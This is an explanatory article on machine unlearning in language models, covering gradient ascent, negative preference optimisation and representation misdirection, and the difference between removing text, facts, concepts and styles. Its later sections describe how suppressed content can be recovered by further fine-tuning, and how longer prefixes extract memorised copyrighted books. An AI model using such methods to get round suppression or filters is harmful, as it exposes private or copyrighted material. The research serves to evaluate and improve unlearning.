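# Removing Learned Content from AI Models: Verbatim Text, Facts, Concepts and Style

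## How models store what they learn, and how it can be taken out

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that chosen content no longer influences what it does. The content can be a page of a novel, one person's phone number, most of what a model can express about virology, or a painter's brushwork. Copyright holders are interested because models sometimes reproduce their work, privacy law lets people ask for their data to be erased, and researchers want to prevent people from getting knowledge about weapons from models.

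A passage, the fact it states and the subject it belongs to are different kinds of target, and a procedure aimed at one may leave the others untouched or damage them. Whether deleting a particular expression leaves the underlying concept intact depends partly on how models store text and partly on how the removal method is designed.

### Tokens, weights and the training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model assigns every entry a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. When a model has memorised a passage, nearly all of these probabilities are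 close to 1, so anyone who supplies the opening words is likely to get the rest.

The model calculates these probabilities using fixed numbers called weights. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model used in many unlearning experiments, has about seven billion weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers representing the text so far (the activations, or internal representation) and transforms it into a new list. The last layer turns its list into next-token probabilities.

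Training sets the model's weights. The developer runs text through the model and computes the training loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Fine-tuning repeats this process after the main training, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most unlearning methods are forms of fine-tuning.

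Training does not store each document in a particular place in the model. An update can change weights throughout the model, and the same weights serve unrelated texts. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn against picturing a model as a database, because nobody can cleanly pick out a training example in the weights and delete it. Much of what a model can express has no single source, because the model generalises from patterns across many examples. Attempts to locate specific knowledge in the weights have had mixed results. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well as updating the regions thought to hold the knowledge. Image generators also store what they learn in weights and present the same difficulty.

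### From deletion requests to whole subjects

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015, and requests to delete personal data motivated much of the early work. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers often interpret Article 17 as also covering models trained on that data, but Bogen and colleagues describe this interpretation as still under debate.

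For a deletion request, the forget set contains examples of what a removal method should remove, and the retain set contains examples of what should stay. In theory the retain set is all the remaining training data, but in practice it is usually a sample or a stand-in. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and the treated model should match it. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as a match between the full distributions of possible outcomes from unlearning and retraining. Agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet this definition.

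Retraining a large model for every removal request costs too much. A developer can prepare for requests by splitting the training data into parts and saving intermediate copies of the model, so that retraining restarts from a copy that never saw the unwanted data. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this method offers verifiable guarantees, but it cannot help with a model that is already trained. Researchers therefore build reference models on a small scale. The benchmark TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200, tries to remove what it learned about 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them, and compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. This comparison is a good control, but Ren and colleagues caution that knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run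 is easier to separate out than knowledge from the main training.

Unlearning research soon expanded beyond deletion requests. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, 2022) extended unlearning from image classifiers to specific token sequences in language models. They were partly motivated by the chatbot Iruda, which had given out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Yao, Xu and Liu (*Large Language Model Unlearning*, 2023) let the forget examples represent a general concept, such as harmfulness, and did not require them to come from the training data. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) aimed to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity using a limited sample of text.

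With that step, the forget set came to represent something broader than the examples in it, and it was no longer clear what a retrained reference model should leave out. To build a reference model without Spider-Man, a developer would have to decide whether photographs of children in Halloween costumes count, an example Bogen and colleagues use. Making a model behave as if particular examples had been left out of its training (untraining) differs from making it behave as if it had never encountered the concept.

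### The common objective

Most methods that change the weights minimise a sum of two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, though methods define "worse" differently. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. λ controls how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Nothing protects the rest of the model when λ is zero, and the model hardly changes when λ is very high. Some methods add a third term that penalises distance from the original model.

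Two retain losses are common. One is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The other is KL divergence, which measures how far the treated model's next-token probabilities have drifted from the original model's. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and recommends KL divergence because it protected retained data more strongly.

### Gradient ascent

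The simplest forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed. For a prompt *x* and an unwanted continuation *y*, with the average running over the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \text{average of } \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each step lowers the probability of the unwanted tokens to try to undo what training did. Jang and colleagues applied this to 200-token sequences in models of up to 2.7 billion weights. They counted a sequence as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text outside its training data. The larger models reached that point with little or no loss on general benchmarks. Removing many sequences at once did substantial damage, but removing them in successive batches reduced it.

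Two features of the formula explain why the damage spreads. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. The method also pushes harder on a token as its probability shrinks, in proportion to one over that probability. When a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the multiplier rises from 2 to 1,000. Wang and colleagues consider this the main cause of excessive unlearning. They also found the strongest effects in the model's early layers, where they believe more general knowledge is stored.

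Second, the formula treats all tokens alike. Ren and colleagues give the example "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Only the title and the year are worth removing, but gradient ascent also lowers the probability of "The author of" and "was born in", which the model needs for many other sentences.

The loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove harmful answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights. After about 200 batches, the loss on the forget examples had climbed above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000, it answered some of the harmful prompts with only blank space, but it also gave nonsense replies to ordinary questions.

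### Gradient ascent with a retain loss

The obvious fix is to add the ordinary training loss on a retain set, a combination called gradient difference, or GradDiff. Each step lowers the probability of the forget examples and raises that of the retain examples, so the effects partly cancel where the two sets share wording. If the retain set contains "Who is the author of" followed by other titles, the model keeps those shared words and the net change falls on the title that differs.

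How far the removal spreads depends heavily on what the retain set contains. Ren and colleagues report that models keep more of their general ability when retain examples have the same sentence structure as the forget examples. The TOFU benchmark includes such matched examples by design, but a developer who does not know in advance what people will ask to have removed may not have any.

Adding a retain loss also leaves the gradient ascent loss without a lower bound. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU with and without a retain loss. When they removed 1 per cent of TOFU's authors, both versions came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth update and then declined drastically. Wang and colleagues found that the KL form of the retain loss did no better. They scored how strongly Llama-2-7B still held the answers on a scale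 from 0 to 1. Removing 5 per cent of the authors lowered the score from 0.77 to 0 for those authors, and from 0.83 to 0.03 for the authors who were supposed to stay.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) supplies the floor. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the rejected half. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

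$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

As *r* approaches zero the loss approaches zero as well, and there is nothing further to gain. Each update has the same direction as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is 1 and NPO coincides with gradient ascent. As an answer becomes less probable, *w* falls towards zero, at a rate controlled by the positive number β. With β at 1, an answer that has dropped to a ninth of its original probability gets a weight of 0.2. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified classifier that Zhang and colleagues could analyse exactly, gradient ascent moved the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, whereas NPO moved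 them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

Researchers combined NPO with a retain loss to remove 10 per cent of the authors in TOFU. Of the methods they tried, only this one largely preserved the model's general abilities while producing answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from those of the retrained reference model. When asked about a removed author, the model answered in fluent sentences that followed the usual pattern but contained wrong details. Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to the reference on the forget set as well, but raising it further undid some of the gain. They suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO acts on the specific facts.

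The brake depends only on how far an answer's probability has already fallen, so it does not distinguish a name from the grammar around it, or a removed author from a similar one. In the 5 per cent test by Wang and colleagues, NPO lowered the score for removed authors to 0.08. The score for rephrased versions of the same material also fell, from 0.41 to 0.08, so the removal extended beyond the exact wording. But the score for retained authors fell from 0.83 to 0.17, while a broader measure of the model's usefulness dropped only from 0.63 to 0.53. A general score can therefore hide large losses in the material most similar to the target. Applying the brake to each token separately raised the retained score to 0.50 and removed the target more thoroughly.

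### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations in the middle of the calculation. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, state it as

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \text{avg}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \text{avg}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x) \rVert^2$$

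The symbol *h*(*x*) is the activation that text *x* produces at one chosen layer. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far along it the target lies. The first term moves the activations of forget text towards that meaningless target. The second keeps the activations of retain text where they were, and α has the same role as λ. When the input is forget text, later layers receive scrambled activations, which lowers the model's confidence in any particular next token and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

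The method came out of work on hazardous knowledge. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues computed the direction by taking the activations for a prompt like "You are a novice at [topic]" and subtracting those for "You are an expert at [topic]". They built the forget set from research papers and code on the relevant topics, without using the test questions, because they meant to remove knowledge of a whole field.

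With this design, unlearning is liable to affect any text that produces activations similar to the target's, whatever its wording. Li and colleagues saw this with their earlier version, where accuracy held up well in college biology and computer science but dropped sharply in introductory virology and computer security. Closely related retain text might have protected those subjects, but it tended to teach the model the hazardous material again, so they used general encyclopaedia articles and accepted the loss. Similarity between the retain and target sets helps with GradDiff, where shared sentence patterns protect the model's language, but shared subject matter can bring the target content back.

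The choice of layer and of *c* also matters. Activations grow longer in deeper layers, and when their length exceeds *c*, the forget loss does not converge. Huu-Tien and colleagues corrected this by scaling the target to the length of each activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) raises the more basic objection that RMU disturbs activations without regard to the features they carry, although different pieces of knowledge have overlapping sets of features. RMU is still a standard point of comparison, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

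### Removal and suppression

None of the four methods comes with a proof that it removes the content from the weights. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that people conflate as "unlearning". Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data, which can be done by retraining the model without that data. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, by fine-tuning the model or putting filters around it.

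Retraining a model without the deleted examples guarantees that they have no effect on the new model. However, it works only for examples that someone can list, and it doesn't guarantee that the model won't output the same content. A model retrained without one phone number can still produce that number, because it has learned from others what phone numbers look like. Suppression can target a broad idea, such as a fictional character, and takes far less computation, but it may leave the content in the weights, where an unusual prompt or further training can bring it out. Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression.

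Ren and colleagues instead sort methods by what they are intended to do, which puts gradient ascent and NPO under removal and RMU under suppression, but they also describe evidence that gradient ascent and its variants suppress too. One experiment compared a model's activations for three groups of TOFU authors: those removed, those retained, and those the model had never trained on. If the removed authors were gone, their activations should have resembled those for the unfamiliar authors. After unlearning, they formed a separate cluster, while the activations for retained and unfamiliar authors stayed close together. Adding a question about a removed author to an ordinary question also spoiled the answer to the ordinary one. The model had apparently learned to fail whenever the forget material appeared. Suppression may be enough for a public chatbot, but it is a weaker protection once outsiders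 can download the weights and fine-tune them.

### Kinds of test

Direct questions show whether the treated model still gives the unwanted answer, although a refusal alone does not establish removal, as Xu and colleagues note. Rewording the questions or changing their format can expose under-forgetting, where content that seems removed when requested one way is still available when requested another way. The same kinds of question about neighbouring material can reveal over-forgetting, which is damage to content meant to stay. Internal probes are small classifiers trained on the model's activations to test whether the right answer is still readable there when the model does not give it. In a relearning test, the experimenter trains the treated model briefly on related data and checks whether the removed content returns faster than a model without it would learn it.

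## Text, fact, concept, style: the levels and how to tell them apart

A reworded question can test whether a model still holds a fact, but not whether it can recite a text. Choosing a test therefore requires deciding whether the target is a text, a fact, a concept or a style. One way to decide is to ask how much could change while the target stayed the same.

A model has memorised a passage verbatim if it can reproduce a long stretch of it exactly, allowing for a slip such as a missing comma but not for a paraphrase.

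A fact stays the same when the wording changes. "Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff" and "The shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds into its flight" are two texts but one fact. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes the usual way unlearning methods fail to remove a fact completely, which is that they erase the form they trained on but leave equivalent forms largely intact.

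Statements that follow from a fact are harder to classify. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has to forget "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The second statement also depends on the tower's location, so it is a separate fact, but anyone who knows the tower is in Paris can work out the capital from it.

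A concept does not depend on any one fact. A model could lose the figure of 73 seconds and still discuss Challenger's crew, the cause of the accident and the inquiry. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) breaks knowledge into triplets of subject, relation and object, and defines a concept precisely as an entity together with every triplet that has it as subject or object. If the entity is Harry Potter, "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts" belongs to the concept, but a triplet linking Hogwarts to its headmaster does not. The definition works for people and events but is less suited to a field such as virology, which has no single entity at its centre.

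A style stays the same when the content changes. The flat prose of an accident report could also describe a shipwreck. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, presenting the same invented facts in five ways, including an interview, a feature story and a ranked list. These are closer to formats than to one author's voice, but they show that facts and the way they are written can vary separately.

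Skills are another case, because the same skill applies to many different problems. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) treats coding and elementary mathematics as skills that a developer might remove while keeping others, and distinguishes this from removing knowledge that came from particular datasets. The survey by Xu and colleagues also lists behaviour and capability as a different kind of target from content and knowledge. One of its examples is removing a model's ability to use one software tool while preserving its use of others. A skill can't be fully written out as a list of statements, so a tester has to set new problems.

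### Hard cases

A telephone number has almost no paraphrases beyond adding spaces or spelling out the digits, so text and fact nearly coincide. But the digits alone are a string, while the statement that they belong to a certain person is a fact, and that fact threatens the person's privacy. A model might complete the number when given the opening words of a web page but fail to answer a direct question about whose number it is, or the other way round, so a deletion request needs both tests.

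In the invented one-line poem "The lake keeps the moon until morning", changing "keeps" to "reflects" preserves what the line reports but ruins the poem, so the natural target for removal is the exact text. But seven words are too few for tests that look for long stretches of copying, and a model could produce them without having seen the poem. A poet might also object to "The pond keeps the moon until dawn", a different text with much the same content and style. A request to remove the poem leaves it unclear whether that line should be removed too.

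The levels are hard to tell apart for a mathematical definition because one statement comes close to being the whole concept. Thousands of textbooks define a prime number in nearly the same words, so no single book is the source. A model might be unable to recite the usual sentence but still give an equivalent one, that a prime has exactly two positive divisors. It might be unable to give either and still work out that 91 is not prime. Reciting the definition tests for text, restating it tests for fact, and calculating with it tests for skill. A model can pass one of these tests while failing another.

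Even facts about a fictional character, which all began in one author's text, reappear in reviews, encyclopaedias, film summaries and fan sites. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an anonymised fantasy novel in its experiments rather than *Harry Potter*, because that series appears so widely in English datasets that it may not represent typical copyrighted work. The scope of a removal request is also unclear. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" could refer to facts about his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.

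### How much one example contributes

Whether the levels come apart in a particular model depends on where the model's knowledge came from. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use two measures of this. The memorisation score, which Feldman introduced in 2020, is

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \; - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

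Here *D* is the training data, *A* is the training procedure and *f* is a model that it produces. Example *i* is an input *x* with its label *y*. The score is the chance that a model gives *x* the label *y* after training on all the data, minus the chance that it does so after training on everything except that example. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a chair. A model will give that answer only if it trained on that photograph, so the score is high. A correctly labelled cat gets a low score because the model can learn the same answer from the other cats in the data.

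Cross-influence, as Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) define it in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, is the same subtraction applied to a different example *j*:

$$\text{xinf}(A, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] \; - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

It measures how much training on one example helps the model with another.

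Language models have no labels of this kind, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's score was the difference in average accuracy between the models that had seen it and those that had not. In a collection of news pages, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Stock-market notices that followed a template scored about 0.04, because many near-copies of each remained in the data. The researchers liken this difference to psychologists' distinction between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general knowledge.

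A model can reproduce a text closely even when the text has a low influence score. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a model, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. Some records had four near-duplicates, each differing from the original by one token in the answer. A record's influence on itself, measured as a change in loss, averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the model reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more closely, scoring 0.36 on a measure of overlap with the original, against 0.07 for unique records. So other records in the training data can help a model learn even exact wording.

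### Two reference models

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two problems with different standards of success. Let *S* be the forget set, and let *S*<sub>full</sub> be every example of the concept in the training data, including unlisted ones.

- Untraining aims to match *A*(*D* \ *S*), a model trained without the forget set.
- Unlearning in the narrow sense aims to match *A*(*D* \ *S*<sub>full</sub>), a model trained without any example of the concept.

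The names follow a distinction in statistics between training, which reduces errors on a finite set of examples, and learning, which carries over to examples outside that set. Unlearning in the narrow sense must also carry over from the supplied examples to other examples of the concept. If the forget set already contains every example of the concept, the two goals are the same.

For untraining, they adopt an existing definition of a close match. Let *U* be the model that the removal method produces. For every set *R* of possible models,

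$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. Small values mean that someone inspecting the weights could hardly tell which procedure produced them. For unlearning in the narrow sense, they call their definition a sketch and leave open how to measure closeness.

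They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model predicts correctly. The forget set holds two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still predicts the circles correctly because it can learn from the several other circles that remain. It gets the star wrong because fewer other stars remain. After unlearning in the narrow sense, it gets every circle and every star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

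The illustration holds only if a model trained without circles or stars would get them wrong, an assumption that Triantafillou and colleagues state and that is sometimes false. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games without check, an attack on the king that the player must answer at once. They then tested the models on the first check in unseen games. These models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on replies to check. The models trained without checks lacked the rule that a check demands a reply. In a related experiment, a model that was given games with checks but never trained to predict the replies put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check.

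Marosi and Antal call this contribution from the rest of the data "corpus support". Because of it, a reference model can have much of a skill without having trained on any example of that skill. A treated model that matched this reference would meet the standard for unlearning in the narrow sense, but could still be too capable for a developer who wanted the skill gone.

Untraining can turn out in three ways, depending on the forget set:

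- If the examples have little influence on themselves or on others, the model does not change.
- If they strongly influence themselves but not others, the model fails on those examples and nothing else.
- If they strongly influence both, the model fails on them and also gets worse at other things.

Removing one copy of a famous speech from the training data would probably have no effect on the model, while removing a private address that appears once would affect only the model's knowledge of that address. Yoon and colleagues describe a case with wider effects, in which a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from another company's model. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, it must lose that improvement too in order to match a reference model retrained without them.

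Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model. Untraining one example from such a model therefore requires almost no change, but unlearning the concept behind the example would require a large one. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. In the simplest version, a bound of ε for one record becomes *k*ε for *k* records.

Near-duplicates raise a similar problem. Triantafillou and colleagues write that if every example in the forget set has a very low memorisation score, untraining should leave the model unchanged. That holds when examples outside the forget set teach the model the same content. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, however, the five strongest influences on a duplicated record were the record itself and its four near-copies. Each had a modest effect alone, but leaving out all five should have a much larger effect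 than any one score suggests.

### Objections and a gap in the definition

Researchers already use the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these don't make clear whether they describe the input or the result, since both kinds of method start from a set of examples. An attempt to remove a single example might have no effect, remove only that example, or damage a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could refer to any of these results. A developer can specify which one they want by naming a reference model.

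They also argue that a common vocabulary is necessary even if each paper states its problem, because confusion about goals has already led researchers to expect the wrong things from methods. In experiments on corrupted training data, methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples. Confusion also leads to the wrong tests. A membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given example was in the training data, is a reasonable test of untraining but a poor test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed, because a model could show no trace of the listed examples and still retain knowledge of the subject.

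Yoon and colleagues agree that the word covers too much, but they would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and use names such as suppression, editing and refusal for the rest. The dispute is partly about words, but there is also a substantive difference between the requests. A list of documents determines its own reference model, whereas a request to forget a subject depends on a policy decision that the training data does not determine, as with Spider-Man and the Halloween costumes.

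Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a partial forget set does not determine which concept it represents, and that in practice a developer may be unable to list every example of that concept. They also accept that their definition does not cover some capabilities, such as edge detection, the ability to find boundaries in an image. Many different images could teach it, and there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. Moves that get out of check are easy to pick out of a chess game, so the definition works for that skill, but it gives little guidance for general reasoning.

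### Instances and domains, data and knowledge

Other researchers classify removal requests by the size of the target. Qiu and colleagues distinguish requests to remove particular text sequences from requests to remove everything about an entity. They note that developers usually handle the second kind by collecting samples of text about the entity, which reduces it to a list of requests of the first kind.

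Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, formalise a similar split. Instance-level forgetting removes a specific statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old", while domain-level forgetting removes the knowledge tied to a coherent subject, such as the Harry Potter universe. They assume a function that assigns each text to a domain. The "real" forget set for a domain is every training text assigned to it. The "ideal" forget set adds texts that carry the same information, including paraphrases and logical consequences, whether or not they appeared in the training data.

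An instance in this sense is therefore a fact, not an exact text. The ideal set describes what the treated model should no longer express. It cannot define a reference model, because it includes sentences that were never in the training data and so cannot be left out of it. Xu and colleagues accept that retraining without the real set remains the most feasible standard, and they use the ideal set to guide how they generate better forget sets.

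Jia and colleagues classify unlearning by what must be removed. Data-level unlearning is the same as untraining. Knowledge-level unlearning erases all knowledge and behaviour that a model could learn or derive from the forget set, so when they test whether a novel has been removed, they also test the model on fan fiction.

Knowledge-level unlearning is close to unlearning in the narrow sense, but the two differ in what they cover. For example, a model could learn about a fictional detective from a novel set in Edinburgh, and also learn where Edinburgh Castle stands. Taken literally, knowledge-level unlearning covers both. Unlearning the detective in the narrow sense doesn't cover the castle's location, because the castle belongs to a different concept.

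The distinctions do not line up with one another, as a single fact in any wording shows:

| Source | Smaller target | Larger target | "Ron is 16 years old", in any wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triantafillou and colleagues | Listed examples (untraining) | Every example of a concept (unlearning in the narrow sense) | Larger, treating the fact as a small concept |
| Xu and colleagues | Instance | Domain | Smaller |
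| Jia and colleagues | Data | Knowledge | Larger |

Copyright is also classified differently. Triantafillou and colleagues class removing specified copyrighted texts as untraining, and removing an artistic style as unlearning in the narrow sense. Jia and colleagues place copyright under knowledge-level unlearning. Which classification is more accurate depends on what the law protects as expression.

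### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model trained on a news article is given the article's opening words, and it recites the rest of the paragraph with probability 0.95. It answers a question about the article's main fact correctly with probability 0.90. A second model, trained on the same data without the article, recites the rest of the paragraph with probability 0.05 and answers the question correctly with probability 0.88.

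The memorisation score of the passage is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The article's influence on the model's answer to the question about the fact is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. Almost all of the model's ability to recite the passage came from the article, but almost none of its ability to state the fact did.

Successful untraining would therefore bring the original model to 0.05 for the passage and 0.88 for the fact. A method that brought it to 0.05 and 0.30 would have removed far more than the article contributed, and someone who tested only recitation would not notice. Unlearning the fact in the narrow sense requires comparison with a third model, trained without any statement of the fact. If that model answers correctly with probability 0.02, the treated model's probability would have to fall from 0.90 to 0.02, and leaving out the article lowers it only to 0.88.

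Jeung and colleagues tested what a model loses when one document is left out of its training. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them. Sixty professors appeared in all five documents, and each document also covered twelve who appeared in no other. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on all five documents and another on four, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. Leaving out one document lowered the score for facts found only there from 83.8 to 5.2. The score for facts that the other documents also contained went from 98.6 to 98.3.

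### The argument that the concept survives

The case for thinking that deletion of an expression leaves its concept intact has two premises:

1. Other support: a model trained without the expression would still express the concept.
2. Precise removal: the method takes away only what the expression added, so the treated model behaves like that retrained model.

If both premises are true, the treated model still expresses the concept. But both depend on the particular model, dataset and method, and either can be false.

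A fact or concept loses its support when the removed text was its only source. This was true of the facts that Jeung and colleagues put in one document, and would be true of a character who appears only in a single unpublished novel. Support is also lost when the forget set includes the other sources, for instance if a publisher lists a novel along with its sequels, study guides and reviews. Support can also be partial, so that a concept survives in a weaker form. Marosi and Antal removed 97 per cent of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with seven billion weights. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for a comparable model trained on the full data.

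Precise removal can fail because the method also removes content that should stay. Jeung and colleagues tested nine versions of removal methods, which should have left the score for shared facts at about 98. Gradient ascent left it at 50.7, and NPO and RMU without an added retain loss left it at 73.4 and 74.0. Some damage was inevitable, because the researchers ran each method until its score for facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70. Even at that point, these three methods had not finished removing the target. Facts unique to the deleted document still scored 24.3 after gradient ascent, 43.0 after NPO and 55.1 after RMU, compared with 5.2 for the retrained model.

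Those leftovers show that removal can also be imprecise because it removes too little. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a finding that gradient ascent and NPO can shift probability from the target sentence to paraphrases of it, so the model stops producing the sentence but still reveals its content. That may be the right result if other documents contain the same information, and Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly treated model should then still be able to answer questions about it. But if the deleted text was the only source, the paraphrase is a remnant of that text.

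The conclusion can therefore be true even when both premises are false. If the method fails to remove a concept, the model may still express it even though the concept has no other support. The concept's survival alone doesn't show whether it had other support or the method failed. Telling these apart requires comparing the model with one that never trained on the text.

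## Word-for-word text

Showing that a model has memorised a passage also requires a comparison with text it never trained on, because a capable model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A passage is memorised if the model's weights store it in some form, and extracted if someone gets the model to reproduce it. Anything extracted must have been memorised, but some memorised passages cannot be extracted. Regurgitation usually means the output itself, including when an ordinary user gets it without trying.

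Output filters and refusal training suppress verbatim output but can leave the passage stored in the model. Cooper considers it well established that further fine-tuning can make the model reproduce it.

### Measuring memorisation

The standard test splits 100 tokens of training text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix, and the model continues with its most probable token at each step. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

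This gives a yes or no, but chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so what matters in practice is how often the suffix would appear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate its probability. For a passage *z* with a prefix of *a* tokens and a suffix of *j* tokens,

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

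They count a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.001, or about one try in a thousand. This threshold is strict because the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied together. If a model gave every token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9, the whole suffix would have a probability of only 0.005. To reach 0.001, the tokens need an average probability of about 0.87.

How much text can be extracted depends on the length of the prefix. With 50-token prefixes, the suffixes extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, an open Meta model, covered about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 800-token prefixes, they covered nearly 80 per cent. A low score on a short prefix is therefore weak evidence that a text is gone. For a novel published after the model's training data ended, coverage of everything but the copyright notice stayed at zero for every prefix length, so longer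 prefixes did not produce false positives there.

Longer matches are also stronger evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When the model had to reproduce only 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54 per cent of the older passages, but the false-positive rate estimated from the newer ones was 1.84 per cent. Predictable wording could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. At 50 tokens (about 37 words), the usual minimum in the field, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

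Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for ignoring this minimum. Its headline result is that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, but that figure combines matches as short as five words from roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The paper also reports unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

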